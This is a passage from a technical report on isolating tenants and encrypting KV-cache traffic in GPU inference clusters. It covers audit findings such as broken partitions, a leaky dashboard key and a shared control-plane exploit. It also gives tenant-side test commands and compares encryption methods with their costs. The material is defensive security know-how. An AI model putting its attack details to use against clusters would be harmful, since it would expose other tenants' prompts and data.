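On another cluster, the testers could list 80 nodes but couldn't get a reply between their own four. The article says their nodes were full members of both their own partition, 0x7001, and the default one, 0x7FFF. NVIDIA uses those values for limited members, and 0xF001 and 0xFFFF for full members. Limited membership of both partitions would explain why the nodes couldn't reach each other. But UFM also lists the default partition as 0x7FFF without showing the membership type, so we can't tell from these values which type the nodes had.

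The missing management key probably explains why the testers could list the other nodes. `ibnetdiscover`, one of the tools they used, sends subnet management packets, which partitions don't restrict. Repairing the partitions alone would therefore not have hidden the nodes. The provider said it had handed over the cluster in a hurry, before finishing its preparations, so this case is weaker evidence about clusters in normal use.

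A dashboard mistakenly showed the testers another tenant's machine. After the provider fixed this, the testers found that only the dashboard separated the tenants. The monitoring key the dashboard used could read every tenant's records, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency.

The most serious case was a shared control plane at the provider whose default-deny policy didn't work. The provider used vCluster, software that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster, but ran the tenants on shared nodes against vCluster's advice. The testers built a working attack in an afternoon, and the provider fixed the problem after a few months of reminders. A real attacker might have been able to read prompts meant for the model-selling company on the same machines, or change its answers. Some users' coding agents would run commands from those answers automatically.

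Nanos and colleagues say in their summary that they read data across tenants. But the only attack on a tenant's workloads they describe in detail was against their own second account, and they don't report reading a stranger's prompts or weights.

The audit can't show how common these faults are. SemiAnalysis tested providers that gave it a cluster, not a random sample, and the article doesn't give the number of clusters with each fault. It also doesn't name the providers in these cases, so nobody else can easily check the findings. Providers that know a rating firm is coming have a reason to prepare, so their clusters might be better than average. The DPU result rests on even less evidence, because the testers checked only a handful of providers for that fault.

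### Whether segmentation is enough

The case for segmentation is strong when the operator configures it properly. NVIDIA argues that InfiniBand's keys control access without the slowdown of encrypting every byte. Oracle's design suggests that segmentation can work even when customers have root access, if the operator automates several overlapping controls.

The audit suggests that this condition often goes unmet, and NVIDIA partly agrees. When it announced preset security profiles for UFM in 2026, NVIDIA said that customers underuse InfiniBand's isolation features and that a minor error could expose sensitive data. The presets should help, because a provider can apply one in minutes instead of working through dozens of settings. But the choice of preset matters, because "Bare Metal Cloud" turns on partitions, while "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" adds the management keys and limits on management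 traffic.

Encryption would still protect the data if a segmentation mistake sent it to the wrong recipient, so there is good reason to use both segmentation and encryption. NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds include isolation and encryption of all internal traffic.

But the audit is weaker evidence for encryption than it may seem. The testers didn't report capturing another tenant's RDMA traffic. Encrypting it wouldn't have hidden the monitoring records or the lists of machines, and it wouldn't have stopped the container escape or the attack through the shared control plane. A provider with these faults should repair the separation before adding encryption.

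### Checks from inside a tenant

UFM can report on its security settings and partition keys, according to NVIDIA's *Security Tab*. Infra Controller compares the actual partitions with the intended ones every 60 seconds by default. It counts machines with missing or unexpected partition keys, and both counts should normally be zero, according to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning*. It also raises an alert if a node is a full member of the default partition.

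These tools run on the provider's side, so an auditor should also test what a tenant can do. The auditor needs the provider's permission and two tenant accounts, with root on a node in each, so that the second account can serve as a safe target. If a test reveals a real customer's details, the auditor should stop and report the exposure, as Nanos and colleagues did with the 532 endpoints.

| Test from the first tenant | Correct result |
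|---|---|
| Run SemiAnalysis's harmless NVIDIAScape test, `cmax run nct-cve-2025-23266 --audit` | The hook doesn't load the test library |
| Connect to the second tenant's nodes over the frontend network | No reply |
| Open the second tenant's storage volume | Access denied |
| Run `saquery` | No machines outside the tenant |
| Run `ibnetdiscover` and `ibhosts` | No machines outside the tenant, and preferably no answer at all |
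| Run `ibping` between the tenant's own nodes | Replies arrive |
| Run `ibping` to the second tenant's node | No reply |
| Query `SM_DISABLE` on each InfiniBand card with `mlxconfig`, then try to set it to 0 | The value is 1 and the card refuses the change |
| Connect to the management controllers of the server and its DPU | No reply |
| Look for `/dev/rshim0` and the network interface `tmfifo_net0` | Neither exists |
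| Query `INTERNAL_CPU_OFFLOAD_ENGINE` on the DPU with `mlxconfig` | `ENABLED(0)`, marked `RO` for read-only |
| List Kubernetes namespaces and nodes | Only the tenant's own |
| Connect to a pod that the network policy blocks | The connection times out |
| Start an RDMA transfer to a pod that should be separate | The transfer fails |
| Query the monitoring system directly with the dashboard's key | Only the tenant's own records |

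A failed `ibping` to the second tenant is evidence of separation only if `ibping` between the tenant's own nodes succeeds. An auditor who tried only forbidden connections on the cluster with 80 visible nodes might have concluded that the network was secure when it was actually broken.

Wiping needs a separate test. The auditor leaves a harmless marker file on the disk and a recognisable pattern in GPU memory, gives up the node, and rents it again through the second account. Neither the file nor the pattern should still be there. The provider has to run the equivalent test on the DPU, because tenants should not be able to leave a file there.

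## Choosing where to encrypt traffic between nodes, and who holds the keys

A cluster can pass all these tests and still fail one a month later, after an administrator mirrors the wrong switch port or adds a node to the wrong partition. Encryption limits the damage from such a mistake, because a machine that wrongly receives packets can't read them without the key.

How well encryption protects traffic between nodes depends on which machines hold the key and where encryption starts and ends. The data is readable at both ends and on any device in between that decrypts it.

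### What encryption adds to segmentation

Segmentation and encryption fail for different reasons, so on a cluster that uses both, an attacker needs two separate faults to read another tenant's traffic. A wrong VLAN setting might let the attacker receive the packets, but they would still need a stolen key to decrypt them.

Encryption also protects traffic when an attacker hijacks a switch on a permitted path or taps a cable, which segmentation can't do. The methods below also let the receiver detect altered packets, so an attacker who can't decrypt the traffic can't change a model's answer by altering a KV cache in transit.

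Even when traffic between nodes is encrypted, an eavesdropper can estimate a prompt's length by counting the packets in its cache transfer.

NVIDIA's argument for relying on InfiniBand's access keys is reasonable for a company that owns the whole site, trusts its switch administrators and tests its partitions. It is weaker for a rented cluster, where the tenant can't inspect the switches and has to trust what the provider says about their settings.

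### Why encryption in the operating system misses RDMA

TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, works on data that a program hands over for sending. Either the program or the operating system's kernel does the encrypting. IPsec encrypts whole packets, and in its ordinary form the kernel does this as each packet passes through. An RDMA transfer, as Inavolu and Hasan set it out, has neither step:

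1. The program adds a request to a queue in memory, such as an instruction to write a block of cache to an address on the decode node.
2. It signals the network card that there is new work.
3. The card reads the request and finds the data in registered memory.
4. The card copies the data out, and the packets leave for the other node.
5. The program checks a second queue to learn that the transfer has finished.

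The kernel never handles the data, so in-kernel IPsec cannot encrypt it. An operator could turn IPsec on, see encrypted packets on the frontend network and wrongly conclude that the caches are safe too. Either the serving software would have to encrypt the caches before step 1, or the card or DPU would have to encrypt them in step 4.

### Where each method starts and ends

| Method | Where encryption starts and ends | Who can still read the data | Does it protect RDMA? |
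|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The two processes or their sidecars | The two nodes | No |
| WireGuard | The two operating systems | The two nodes | No |
| MACsec | The two ends of one cable | The two nodes and every switch between them | Yes, on RoCE |
| IPsec on the network card | The two cards | The two nodes | Yes, on RoCE |
| PSP | The two cards | The two nodes | Only if the card's software applies it to RDMA |
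| Ultra Ethernet's security layer | The two cards | The two nodes, and other nodes in the job if they share a key | Yes, on Ultra Ethernet |
| NVLink encryption | The two GPUs | Software that controls either GPU | No, it covers a different link |
| Encryption in the serving software | The two serving processes | The two nodes | Yes, on any network |

Mutual TLS and WireGuard suit the control messages that serving processes send each other over ordinary connections. WireGuard, a Linux kernel program, builds encrypted tunnels between machines. Each machine has its own key pair and a list of its partners' public keys, which is simpler to set up than a certificate for every process. But the tunnel identifies only the machine, not the process, so a hijacked monitoring container on a decode node may be able to use the same tunnel as the serving container. Mutual TLS is the better choice where a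 sidecar works, with WireGuard as a reasonable fallback.

### MACsec and the switches

MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic between two directly connected devices. In the setup Nokia describes, an administrator gives both ends of the link the same long-term secret, and each end uses it to derive a key for encrypting other keys. One end then generates a random key for the data, sends it to the other end encrypted with the derived key, and replaces it periodically.

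When a prefill node sends a cache to a decode node over MACsec, the switch between them decrypts the cache and re-encrypts it under a different key. MACsec therefore prevents someone who taps a cable from reading the cache, but not someone who controls the switch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* also concludes that every device on the path must be trustworthy. The article promotes Rambus, which sells chip designs for MACsec, IPsec and Ultra Ethernet security, so its advice to use all three deserves some scepticism, but its account of MACsec's weakness follows directly from how the protocol works.

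MACsec operates underneath RDMA, so applications don't have to change. At a Linux networking conference in July 2026, Inavolu and Hasan presented a system in which a DPU builds the RoCE packets and its hardware encrypts them just before they leave. Linux could already pass MACsec work to hardware, but they found that Kubernetes also needed information about which nodes could encrypt RDMA. Their software, DRANet-Sec, publishes that information, so a pod can request a device that supports both RDMA and MACsec. Without such a request, the scheduler might place a serving pod on a node that sends the pod's caches in plaintext.

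### IPsec and PSP

IPsec can protect RoCE if the network card does the encrypting. The keys are at the two ends of the connection, so the switches carry only encrypted data. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*, another article that promotes Rambus, still recommends IPsec for RoCE. The main weakness is that the card may apply one key to all traffic between two addresses, which is why another user of the same card could forge packets in the NeVerMore tests.

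Google wanted a separate key for each connection. In Google's *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*, the company says it rejected IPsec for lacking this and designed PSP instead. PSP works like this:

1. The receiver's network card generates a secret, the device key, which nobody should be able to read out of the card.
2. A sender asks the receiver for a connection key. The receiver's card picks an index number, computes a key from the device key and that number, and returns both.
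3. The sender encrypts its packets with the connection key and puts the index number in each header.
4. For each packet, the receiver's card computes the connection key again from the index number.

With PSP, the receiver doesn't have to store a key for each sender. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* gives this as the reason PSP can handle many thousands of partners. IPsec needs extra memory on the network card for each partner.

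PSP doesn't specify how step 2 happens. *PSP Security Protocol*, in the Linux kernel documentation, suggests that two programs could agree on keys over TLS and then switch to PSP. During the switch, a Linux connection accepts both plaintext and encrypted packets, so an operator should make sure the programs complete it before they send anything sensitive.

### Ultra Ethernet's secure domains

Ultra Ethernet is a newer way of doing RDMA over Ethernet, designed for AI clusters and supercomputers. Its specification (Ultra Ethernet Consortium, 2025) includes an optional security layer called TSS. TSS treats every switch as untrusted and relies on a protected part of each network card to hold the keys and encrypt traffic.

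A management program groups the cards into secure domains, and each domain has one 256-bit secret. The cards can use the secret in three ways:

- In direct mode, every card encrypts with the secret itself.
- In cluster mode, each card derives its own sending key from the secret and its address. A receiver derives the same key from the address in the packet.
- In client-server mode, only the server holds the secret. Each client gets a single key, which the server can derive again whenever it needs it.

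Switches still have to report congestion, which they do by marking packets or cutting off their contents. A receiver can't check whether such a change is genuine, so TSS limits what a shortened packet can do. Such a packet can affect the sending rate, for instance, but it can't open a connection or write data to memory.

TSS requires a card to drop all traffic in a domain and alert the management program if too many packets fail authentication. This rule makes forgery harder, but an attacker who can send forged packets to a card might be able to cut it off without knowing any key. An operator should therefore also use network filters to block packets from unknown senders before they reach the cards.

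### NVLink and the SL5 draft

None of the network encryption methods covers NVLink. In the running example, someone would have to open a server to tap its NVLink connections, but the exposure is greater in racks where NVLink cables join several servers.

The SL5 draft standard requires encryption there anyway. According to Thiergart and colleagues, accelerators such as GPUs must encrypt everything they send each other over chip-to-chip links if they handle the most sensitive weights. The draft also requires a second kind of encryption, to keep data from the server that houses the GPU:

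1. Data arrives at the GPU still encrypted by the machine it came from.
2. The GPU blocks the host's access to the relevant memory and only then decrypts the data.
3. When the GPU has finished, it encrypts the results before it lets the host back in.

The keys stay in a secure component that the host can't read. If this worked as intended, it would stop an attacker with root on a decode node from reading the weights and caches on its GPUs, which network encryption alone can't do.

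Current GPUs don't fully meet the requirement. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, whereas the draft requires the GPU to do both itself. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats their commercial products are meant to resist. Since such features take years to develop, the draft says labs should press chip makers for them while the chips are still being designed.

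For links between buildings or cities, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. An ordinary inference operator has little reason to use two devices, and can leave encrypting NVLink until last.

### What an operator can use in late 2026

IPsec and MACsec are the established options for RoCE. NVIDIA's BlueField and ConnectX cards support PSP in hardware, but Linux supports it only for TCP connections, and only on machines with a suitable card. Turning on PSP in Linux therefore doesn't protect KV caches sent over RoCE. Google describes PSP as independent of the transport, so its design doesn't rule out RDMA, but an operator needs card software that applies PSP to RDMA traffic.

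TSS is newer. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (July 2026) contain only one change to it, a clarification about direct mode. The previous update, described in the consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026), changed the pseudocode for deriving keys to match the reference implementation. Two cards could compute different keys if one maker followed the old pseudocode and the other followed the reference implementation, so an operator who mixes brands should test them together.

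Rambus offers TSS designs that run at up to 1.6 Tb/s, but operators can't install them because they are blocks for chip makers to build into network cards. Broadcom (2026) lists TSS group keys, MACsec and PSP as security options for AI networks in a table it calls illustrative. A card can support Ultra Ethernet without TSS, so buyers should ask about TSS specifically. A cluster that runs RoCE would have to change its transport to use TSS.

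MACsec, IPsec, PSP and TSS don't protect native InfiniBand traffic, because MACsec works on Ethernet frames and the other three work on IP packets. The serving software would have to encrypt the traffic instead. The prefill process would encrypt each cache block for one specific decode process before the network card reads it, and that decode process would decrypt the block after it arrives.

Encrypting data in the serving software can protect it from an intruder who guesses an RDMA key, which encryption on the network card can't do. When the intruder uses the key to read a partner's memory, the partner's card sends the data over the intruder's own connection, where the intruder can decrypt it. If the serving software keeps only encrypted blocks in the memory it exposes, the intruder gets blocks encrypted for someone else and can't read them. But somebody has to add this encryption to the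 transfer software, and the GPUs or CPUs have to perform it.

**Cloud providers.** Google says it uses PSP for traffic within and between its data centres, TLS for connections to users, and IPsec between sites when it needs to work with other companies' equipment. That statement is broad, so a customer who rents GPU nodes should ask whether it includes RDMA on the backend network. Oracle's published account of InfiniBand security focuses on partitions, locked cards and management keys. NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds include encrypting all internal traffic, but a provider may not meet them. Customers should get written confirmation of whether RDMA traffic is encrypted, which device decrypts it and who holds the keys.

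### A key for each pair, or one for the whole job

The simplest way to contain an intruder is to give each pair of nodes its own key. This is easy in the running example, which has six pairs, only four of which exchange caches. But *n* nodes form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 nodes would need 499,500 keys. Each node would have to hold 999 of them, or many more if every card or connection had its own. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium gives this burden as a main reason for designing TSS.

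A group key removes the burden but lets every member read the others' traffic. Cluster mode applies PSP's idea of derived keys to a whole job. Each card sends with a different key, which can make the mode look safer than it is. All members hold the domain's secret, and the sender's address is in the packet, so any member can derive any other member's key. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium acknowledges in its specification that TSS doesn't isolate the members of a domain from each other.

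Suppose an intruder has root on one decode node, can extract every key it uses, and gets copies of the other nodes' packets from a mirrored switch port. Four links carry caches, with one link from each prefill node to each decode node.

| Key arrangement | What the intruder obtains | Cache traffic the intruder can read |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption | No keys needed | All four links |
| A key for each pair of nodes | Two pair keys | The node's own two links |
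| PSP, if the cards apply it to RDMA | The keys for the node's own connections | The node's own two links |
| TSS in direct or cluster mode, with one domain | The domain's secret | All four links |
| TSS in client-server mode, with a domain for each prefill node | One client key from each domain | The node's own two links |

If the load is even, each link carries about a quarter of the caches. The intruder can already read the half sent to the hijacked node. A group key exposes the other half. It also lets the intruder forge a cache that appears to come from a prefill node, if their equipment can send packets with that node's address.

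Client-server mode fits this cluster well. Each prefill node acts as the server in its own domain, and both decode nodes are clients in both domains. This effectively gives each prefill-decode pair its own key, but a prefill node can derive its clients' keys, so it doesn't need to store them. The two prefill nodes shouldn't share a domain secret, because an intruder on one could then derive the keys for the other's clients. The consortium suggests this mode for inference clusters that serve different tenants' models.

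The table assumes that an intruder with root on the host can read the card's TSS secret. TSS is supposed to prevent this by keeping the secret inside the protected part of the card. If that protection holds, the intruder can use the node's own connections but can't decrypt packets copied from elsewhere, and a group key is much less dangerous. But the specification doesn't cover attacks on the card's privileged parts or its kernel driver, which an attacker with root controls. If the secret reaches the card through the driver, the attacker can copy it on the way. The specification leaves the delivery method to each implementation, so the operator has to ask the card's maker which method it uses.

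Engineers are also proposing group secrets for other protocols. *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Xia, Jiang and Yue, 2026) describes a version of IPsec's packet encryption in which machines derive their data keys from a small set of root keys and information in each packet. With any such design, an operator should again ask who holds the root key.

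### How often to replace a key

TSS encrypts with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that needs a different starting number for every packet encrypted under the same key. If a card reuses a number, an eavesdropper can work out how the two packets' contents differ and may be able to forge others. TSS includes a packet counter in the number to prevent reuse. A card that restarts and loses its count must get a new value, called an epoch, from the management program before it sends anything.

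Even with no repeats, the cipher's safety margin shrinks as the number of packets grows. The consortium's members agreed on a limit of between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on how cautious the security assumptions are. Fast networks reach the lower figure quickly:

2²⁷ packets × 4,096 bytes ≈ 550 GB, and 550 GB ÷ 100 GB/s ≈ 5.5 seconds.

The 100 GB/s figure is the speed of an 800 Gb/s port. The ports in the running example are half as fast, so they take twice as long.

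| Packets of 4,096 bytes | Why the number matters | Time at 400 Gb/s | Time at 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁷ | Strictest limit for one key | 11 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| 2³¹ | TSS connections must close and reopen | 2.9 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 2³² | Interval in the specification's rekeying example | 5.9 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 2³⁴·⁵ | Loosest limit for one key | 33 minutes | 17 minutes |

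Real traffic comes in bursts, so a key lasts longer than this in practice. Each port in the running example carries 1 GB of an 8 GB cache and would reach the strictest limit after about 550 cache transfers. A busy cluster might reach that limit many times a day, far too often for an administrator to replace keys by hand.

In cluster mode, the cards can replace their sending keys automatically by using part of the packet counter to derive each key. In the specification's example, the key changes about every 2³² packets, 32 times the strictest limit. To stay within that limit, an operator can set `Rekey_Mask` to `0xFFFFF8000000` and `Rekey_Shift` to 27, which produces a new key every 2²⁷ packets.

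Automatic rekeying protects the cipher, but an intruder who has the domain's secret can derive every new key. The intruder's access ends only when the management program generates a new secret independently of the old one.

PSP's device key usually changes once a day, but that is a separate matter because the device key produces connection keys and doesn't encrypt the data itself. A connection that ran at 400 Gb/s all day would send about a trillion packets, about 40 times the consortium's loosest limit. If the operator applied that limit to PSP, busy connections would need new keys at least every half hour.

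The old device key stays in the card until the next rotation so that existing connections can continue. On some cards, the host can request the key for any index number. An intruder with root on such a node could use this to decrypt traffic to the node that they had recorded earlier, possibly up to two days before. The Linux documentation tells driver developers to discard both device keys at start-up on these cards, so that a machine's next user doesn't inherit connection keys that the previous user knew. A provider that rents out whole nodes should check that its driver does this.

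### Replayed packets

An attacker on the network path can record an encrypted packet and resend it later without knowing the key. The receiving card would decrypt it and might write an old piece of cache over a newer one.

PSP leaves replay protection to other layers. TCP's sequence numbers, which put data in order, also expose most replayed packets. An operator who uses PSP for RDMA needs to know what detects replays instead, especially since RoCE's 24-bit sequence numbers wrap around after 16.8 million packets, or about 1.4 seconds at 400 Gb/s.

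TSS relies on Ultra Ethernet's own sequence numbers. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains that an encrypted connection must close after two billion packets, before its numbers repeat. An attacker could also replay the packet that opened an old connection. To prevent this, the receiver can choose a random first number, which adds a round trip. Or it can remember the last number it accepted and refuse anything lower, which usually avoids the delay.

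One of Ultra Ethernet's delivery modes has no built-in protection against replays. It is meant for operations that are harmless if repeated, such as writing the same data to the same place. Repeating a KV cache write is harmless only until the server reuses that memory for another conversation, so an operator shouldn't use this mode for caches unless the card detects replays in some other way.

### Checking a machine before giving it a key

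Encryption is of little use if the management program gives keys to any machine that asks. It can demand proof of a machine's identity and software first, which is called attestation:

1. The management program sends the device a random number, so that the device can't reuse an old answer.
2. The device signs the number, together with fingerprints of its firmware, using an identity key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
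3. The program checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.
4. If everything matches, it encrypts the group or pair key so that only this device can open it, and sends it.

The operator should repeat the check whenever the keys change. TSS assumes that somebody has attested the cards but doesn't say how, so the operator has to build or buy this step. The SL5 draft requires accelerators with built-in identity keys, and tells labs to test a sample of the chips before accepting them, to confirm that their proofs are valid and that they reject unsigned firmware.

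Attestation would help against a tenant who alters a DPU's firmware to spy on the next tenant, because the firmware's fingerprint would no longer match. It does much less against an attacker who takes over the serving process through a bug in approved software, because the firmware is unchanged, so the node passes the check and the attacker keeps using its keys. Thiergart and colleagues raise a related problem for accelerators, where an attacker may be able to steal data by combining operations that are each authorised.

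Once the operator discovers the intrusion, pair keys make the response simple, because the node's partners just delete theirs. A TSS domain in direct or cluster mode needs a new secret for every remaining member:

1. The management program sends the new secret to every card except the hijacked one.
2. The cards accept both secrets for a short period while they switch over.
3. Each card starts sending with the new secret.
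4. The cards stop accepting the old one.

The hijacked node can still communicate with the others until step 4, so the operator should also block it at the switch immediately. The specification lets the management program send instructions for deriving the new secret instead of the secret itself. That would be a mistake here if the derivation started from the old secret, because the hijacked node has that secret too.

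The management program and the devices also need a safe way to agree on the key that protects these messages, because a strong cipher is no help if an attacker can work out its key. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US post-quantum standards. They didn't name the algorithms, so an operator should list the key-exchange method behind every TLS, WireGuard, IPsec and PSP connection and plan to move each one to the post-quantum standards.

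### A choice for the four nodes

In the running example, the operator should start with mutual TLS between the sidecars, because an attacker can use control messages to run code, and the software for mutual TLS already exists.

If the backend network runs RoCE, the next step is IPsec on the network cards, with a separate key for each of the four pairs that exchange caches. MACsec is an acceptable substitute if the operator owns the switches and worries mainly about someone tapping the cables. With MACsec on a rented cluster, the provider can read all traffic at its switches, so a tenant who doesn't trust the provider should use encryption between the cards or in the serving software.

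On InfiniBand, the operator must either add encryption to the serving software or rely on partitions. Well-tested partitions are probably enough for a freely available model and low-sensitivity prompts. A service that handles medical or legal conversations on shared switches has a stronger reason to encrypt its caches, provided its users can tolerate the added delay.

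## What encryption costs, and how to check that it is working

The slowdown from encryption depends mostly on which device does the encrypting. Dedicated circuits in a network card or GPU can encrypt data nearly as fast as it arrives, while software on the CPU can be far slower. The most careful measurements cover traffic inside a single server. There are fewer published results for RDMA between servers, and none above 100 Gb/s.

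### Inside one server

Confidential computing blocks access by the host's administrator and encrypts data passing between the processor and GPUs. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, it also encrypts NVLink traffic. It is the closest commercially available option to the protection that the SL5 draft requires for accelerators.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested one server with eight B200 GPUs, the same number and model as a node in the running example. They ran each workload with confidential computing on and then off, using identical disks and model files. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have a reason to prefer results that show a small slowdown. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds.

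| Workload | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Serving a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% of throughput |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% of throughput |
| Serving a small model on one GPU with unmodified software | 34% to 39% of throughput |
| Serving on one GPU with patched software | Usually about 1% or less |
| Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 10% to 13% more time |
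| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

The figures for four and eight GPUs come from prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs rose to about 14%, because GPUs communicate most during prefill, and prefill takes up more of the run when answers are short. Single runs also varied a lot. The same eight-GPU test gave losses of 4.8% in one series and 1.1% in another, so Asad and Grunseid repeated it five times in each of two sessions and got 2.8% and 3.6%.

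Confidential computing slows inference partly by adding about 12 microseconds to each command that the main processor sends to the GPU. In a test with vLLM, generating one token for each of eight users took about 185 commands. The delays added 2.3 ms to a step that normally took 4.5 ms, and throughput fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of commands and sending it as one.

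The processor also has to wait while each new token is copied back from the GPU, a job that serving software normally does in the background. This wait caused the 34% to 39% loss on one GPU. The patched software moves the copying to a separate thread, so the GPU can keep working.

Patches can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Bulk copies between GPUs were about 11% slower when dedicated copying hardware handled them, and about 18% slower when the GPU's main processing units did. Encryption raised the time for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The paper gives a slowdown of about 10% for all-reduce, the operation that combines partial results in tensor parallelism, but its measurements, 185 GB/s without encryption and 156 GB/s with it, show a drop of 16%. Serving slows down much less than any of these operations because the GPUs spend only part of their time communicating.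 Training slows down more than serving because its GPUs communicate more.

Other researchers found larger slowdowns. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured performance losses of 13% to 27% when serving models on the newer B300. In one test, they recovered 57% of the loss by switching off one scheduling option in vLLM. They work for Phala, which is also in this business, and most of their figures come from single runs. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, used one H200, an older GPU, to serve a small Llama model with prompts and answers of 128 tokens. Throughput fell by 63% with one request at a time and by 35% with 64 at a time.

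The low single-digit figures are therefore realistic for a well-tuned service with long answers, but an operator who turns the feature on without tuning should expect to lose more. The loss is worth measuring on the actual workload, with a restart between runs. Asad and Grunseid once recorded a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state.

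None of these studies measured traffic between nodes, which could be a serious problem in the running example. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential computing stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly. A KV cache therefore has to go from the GPU to its node's main processor, across the network to the other node's processor, and then to that node's GPU. They measured the path between processor and GPU at about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another.

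If an 8 GB cache is split evenly across the eight GPUs, the two crossings would take roughly 0.2 seconds at the higher speed and 0.6 seconds at the lower, compared with 0.02 seconds for direct RDMA through all eight ports. An operator who wants confidential computing may do better to run prefill and decode on the same node. A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually let a network card work inside the protected area, but the test machine didn't support it.

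### Between servers

The most relevant result for RoCE comes from *Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption* (Diamond, 2022), a thesis from the US Air Force's graduate school. Diamond connected two workstations through BlueField-2 cards with 100 Gb/s ports and encrypted RoCE traffic with IPsec in the cards' hardware. With packet sizes from 256 to 4,096 bytes, encrypted throughput peaked at nearly 86 Gb/s, slightly below the unencrypted result.

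The same cards reached less than 5 Gb/s when they applied IPsec to ordinary Ethernet traffic, because those packets went through the card's software first. Diamond also cites earlier work in which three older NVIDIA devices couldn't encrypt RoCE in hardware. In a post on NVIDIA's forum, *CX6-DX Crypto enable card IPsec full offload performance*, one user reported that they could not get above 58 Gb/s on a ConnectX-6 Dx with a 100 Gb/s port and 9,000-byte packets. NVIDIA warns that IPsec bandwidth may be limited on that card and on BlueField-2 at 100 Gb/s or more.

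BALBOA, a programmable network card design from Heer and colleagues, shows that encryption doesn't have to slow RDMA down much. It runs on an AMD Alveo U55C, a card whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. On a 100 Gb/s network, it encrypted RoCE traffic at full link speed once transfers reached 32 kB, adding 25 nanoseconds of delay.

However, BALBOA's encryption is too weak to reuse. It uses AES in a mode called ECB, which encrypts each 16-byte block separately. Identical blocks therefore produce identical output, and an eavesdropper can see where data repeats. ECB also can't detect altered packets. A safer mode needs more circuitry, and Heer and colleagues didn't test one.

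Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026), in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, tried encrypting in the switch instead, which would save operators from buying special network cards. They programmed an Intel Tofino switch to run AES, also in ECB mode, between two servers with 40 Gb/s cards. Each 16-byte block had to pass through the switch's circuits ten times. The switch reached 1.9 Gb/s with 128-byte payloads, lost many packets at 256 bytes and couldn't handle 384-byte payloads. At 1.9 Gb/s, sending an 8 GB cache would take 34 seconds.

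The design is far from usable for KV caches because RoCE payloads can be 4,096 bytes, although Bångsbo and colleagues suggest that it is ready for production. It also leaves the cable between the server and the switch unprotected, and Intel is phasing out the switch.

The fastest IPsec result is for TCP, not RDMA. Chelsio's *Accelerated Inline IPsec Communication with T7* (2026) reports up to 183 Gb/s incoming and 176 Gb/s outgoing on a T7 card with a 200 Gb/s port. The test used 1,500-byte packets and writes of 4 KB to 256 KB. Chelsio makes the card and chose the test, so these speeds are probably close to the card's best.

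There is less evidence about how MACsec and PSP affect performance. The equipment maker Extreme Networks says its MACsec hardware runs at the link's full speed, except for a small loss to the extra headers, but it gives no measurements. Google says encrypting in software took about 0.7% of its processing power before it moved the work to network cards with PSP. That figure shows why Google wanted the hardware, but it doesn't measure how fast PSP runs on one link.

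All of these results come from links slower than the example's 400 Gb/s ports. A card that keeps up at 100 Gb/s may have an encryption circuit that can't go any faster, so the operator has to test the actual cards at 400 Gb/s.

### Whether a user would notice

Suppose encryption took 5% or 20% of the throughput of the ports in the running example. These are assumed losses, chosen to show how much the answer matters. An 8 GB KV cache would then take this long to transfer:

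| Throughput lost | Through one port | Through all eight ports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 ms | 20 ms |
| 5% | 168 ms | 21 ms |
| 20% | 200 ms | 25 ms |

In the worst case, the user waits 40 ms longer for the first token. Few people would notice that, especially since the prefill node takes far longer to process the prompt. The rest of the answer arrives at the usual speed because the decode node already has the cache.

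The loss matters more on a busy link. If a port is already in use 85% of the time, losing 5% of its capacity raises that to about 89%, and transfers queue a little longer. With a 20% loss, traffic would exceed the port's remaining capacity by about 6%, and the queue would keep growing until the operator turned users away or added capacity. Operators should therefore check how busy their links are at peak times before deciding that the loss is acceptable.

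Encrypting in the serving software, the main option on InfiniBand, could cause a delay that users would notice. Heer and colleagues got about 3.6 GB/s from all 16 cores of an AMD EPYC 7302P, a speed at which encrypting an 8 GB cache would take 2.2 seconds. But Asad and Grunseid say that a single core of their newer Intel Xeon can encrypt nearly 13.9 GB/s, which would reduce the time to about 0.6 seconds, and several cores could share the job. Part of the difference comes from how Heer and colleagues triggered the encryption. Neither figure includes the time to move the cache out of GPU memory, so an operator should build a small test before deciding whether to use this option.

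### When RoCE stays in plain form

Encryption can fail without stopping the traffic. Two users of NVIDIA's forum reported that RoCE packets stayed readable after they had set up IPsec. User error could explain either case, but both are useful examples of what to look for.

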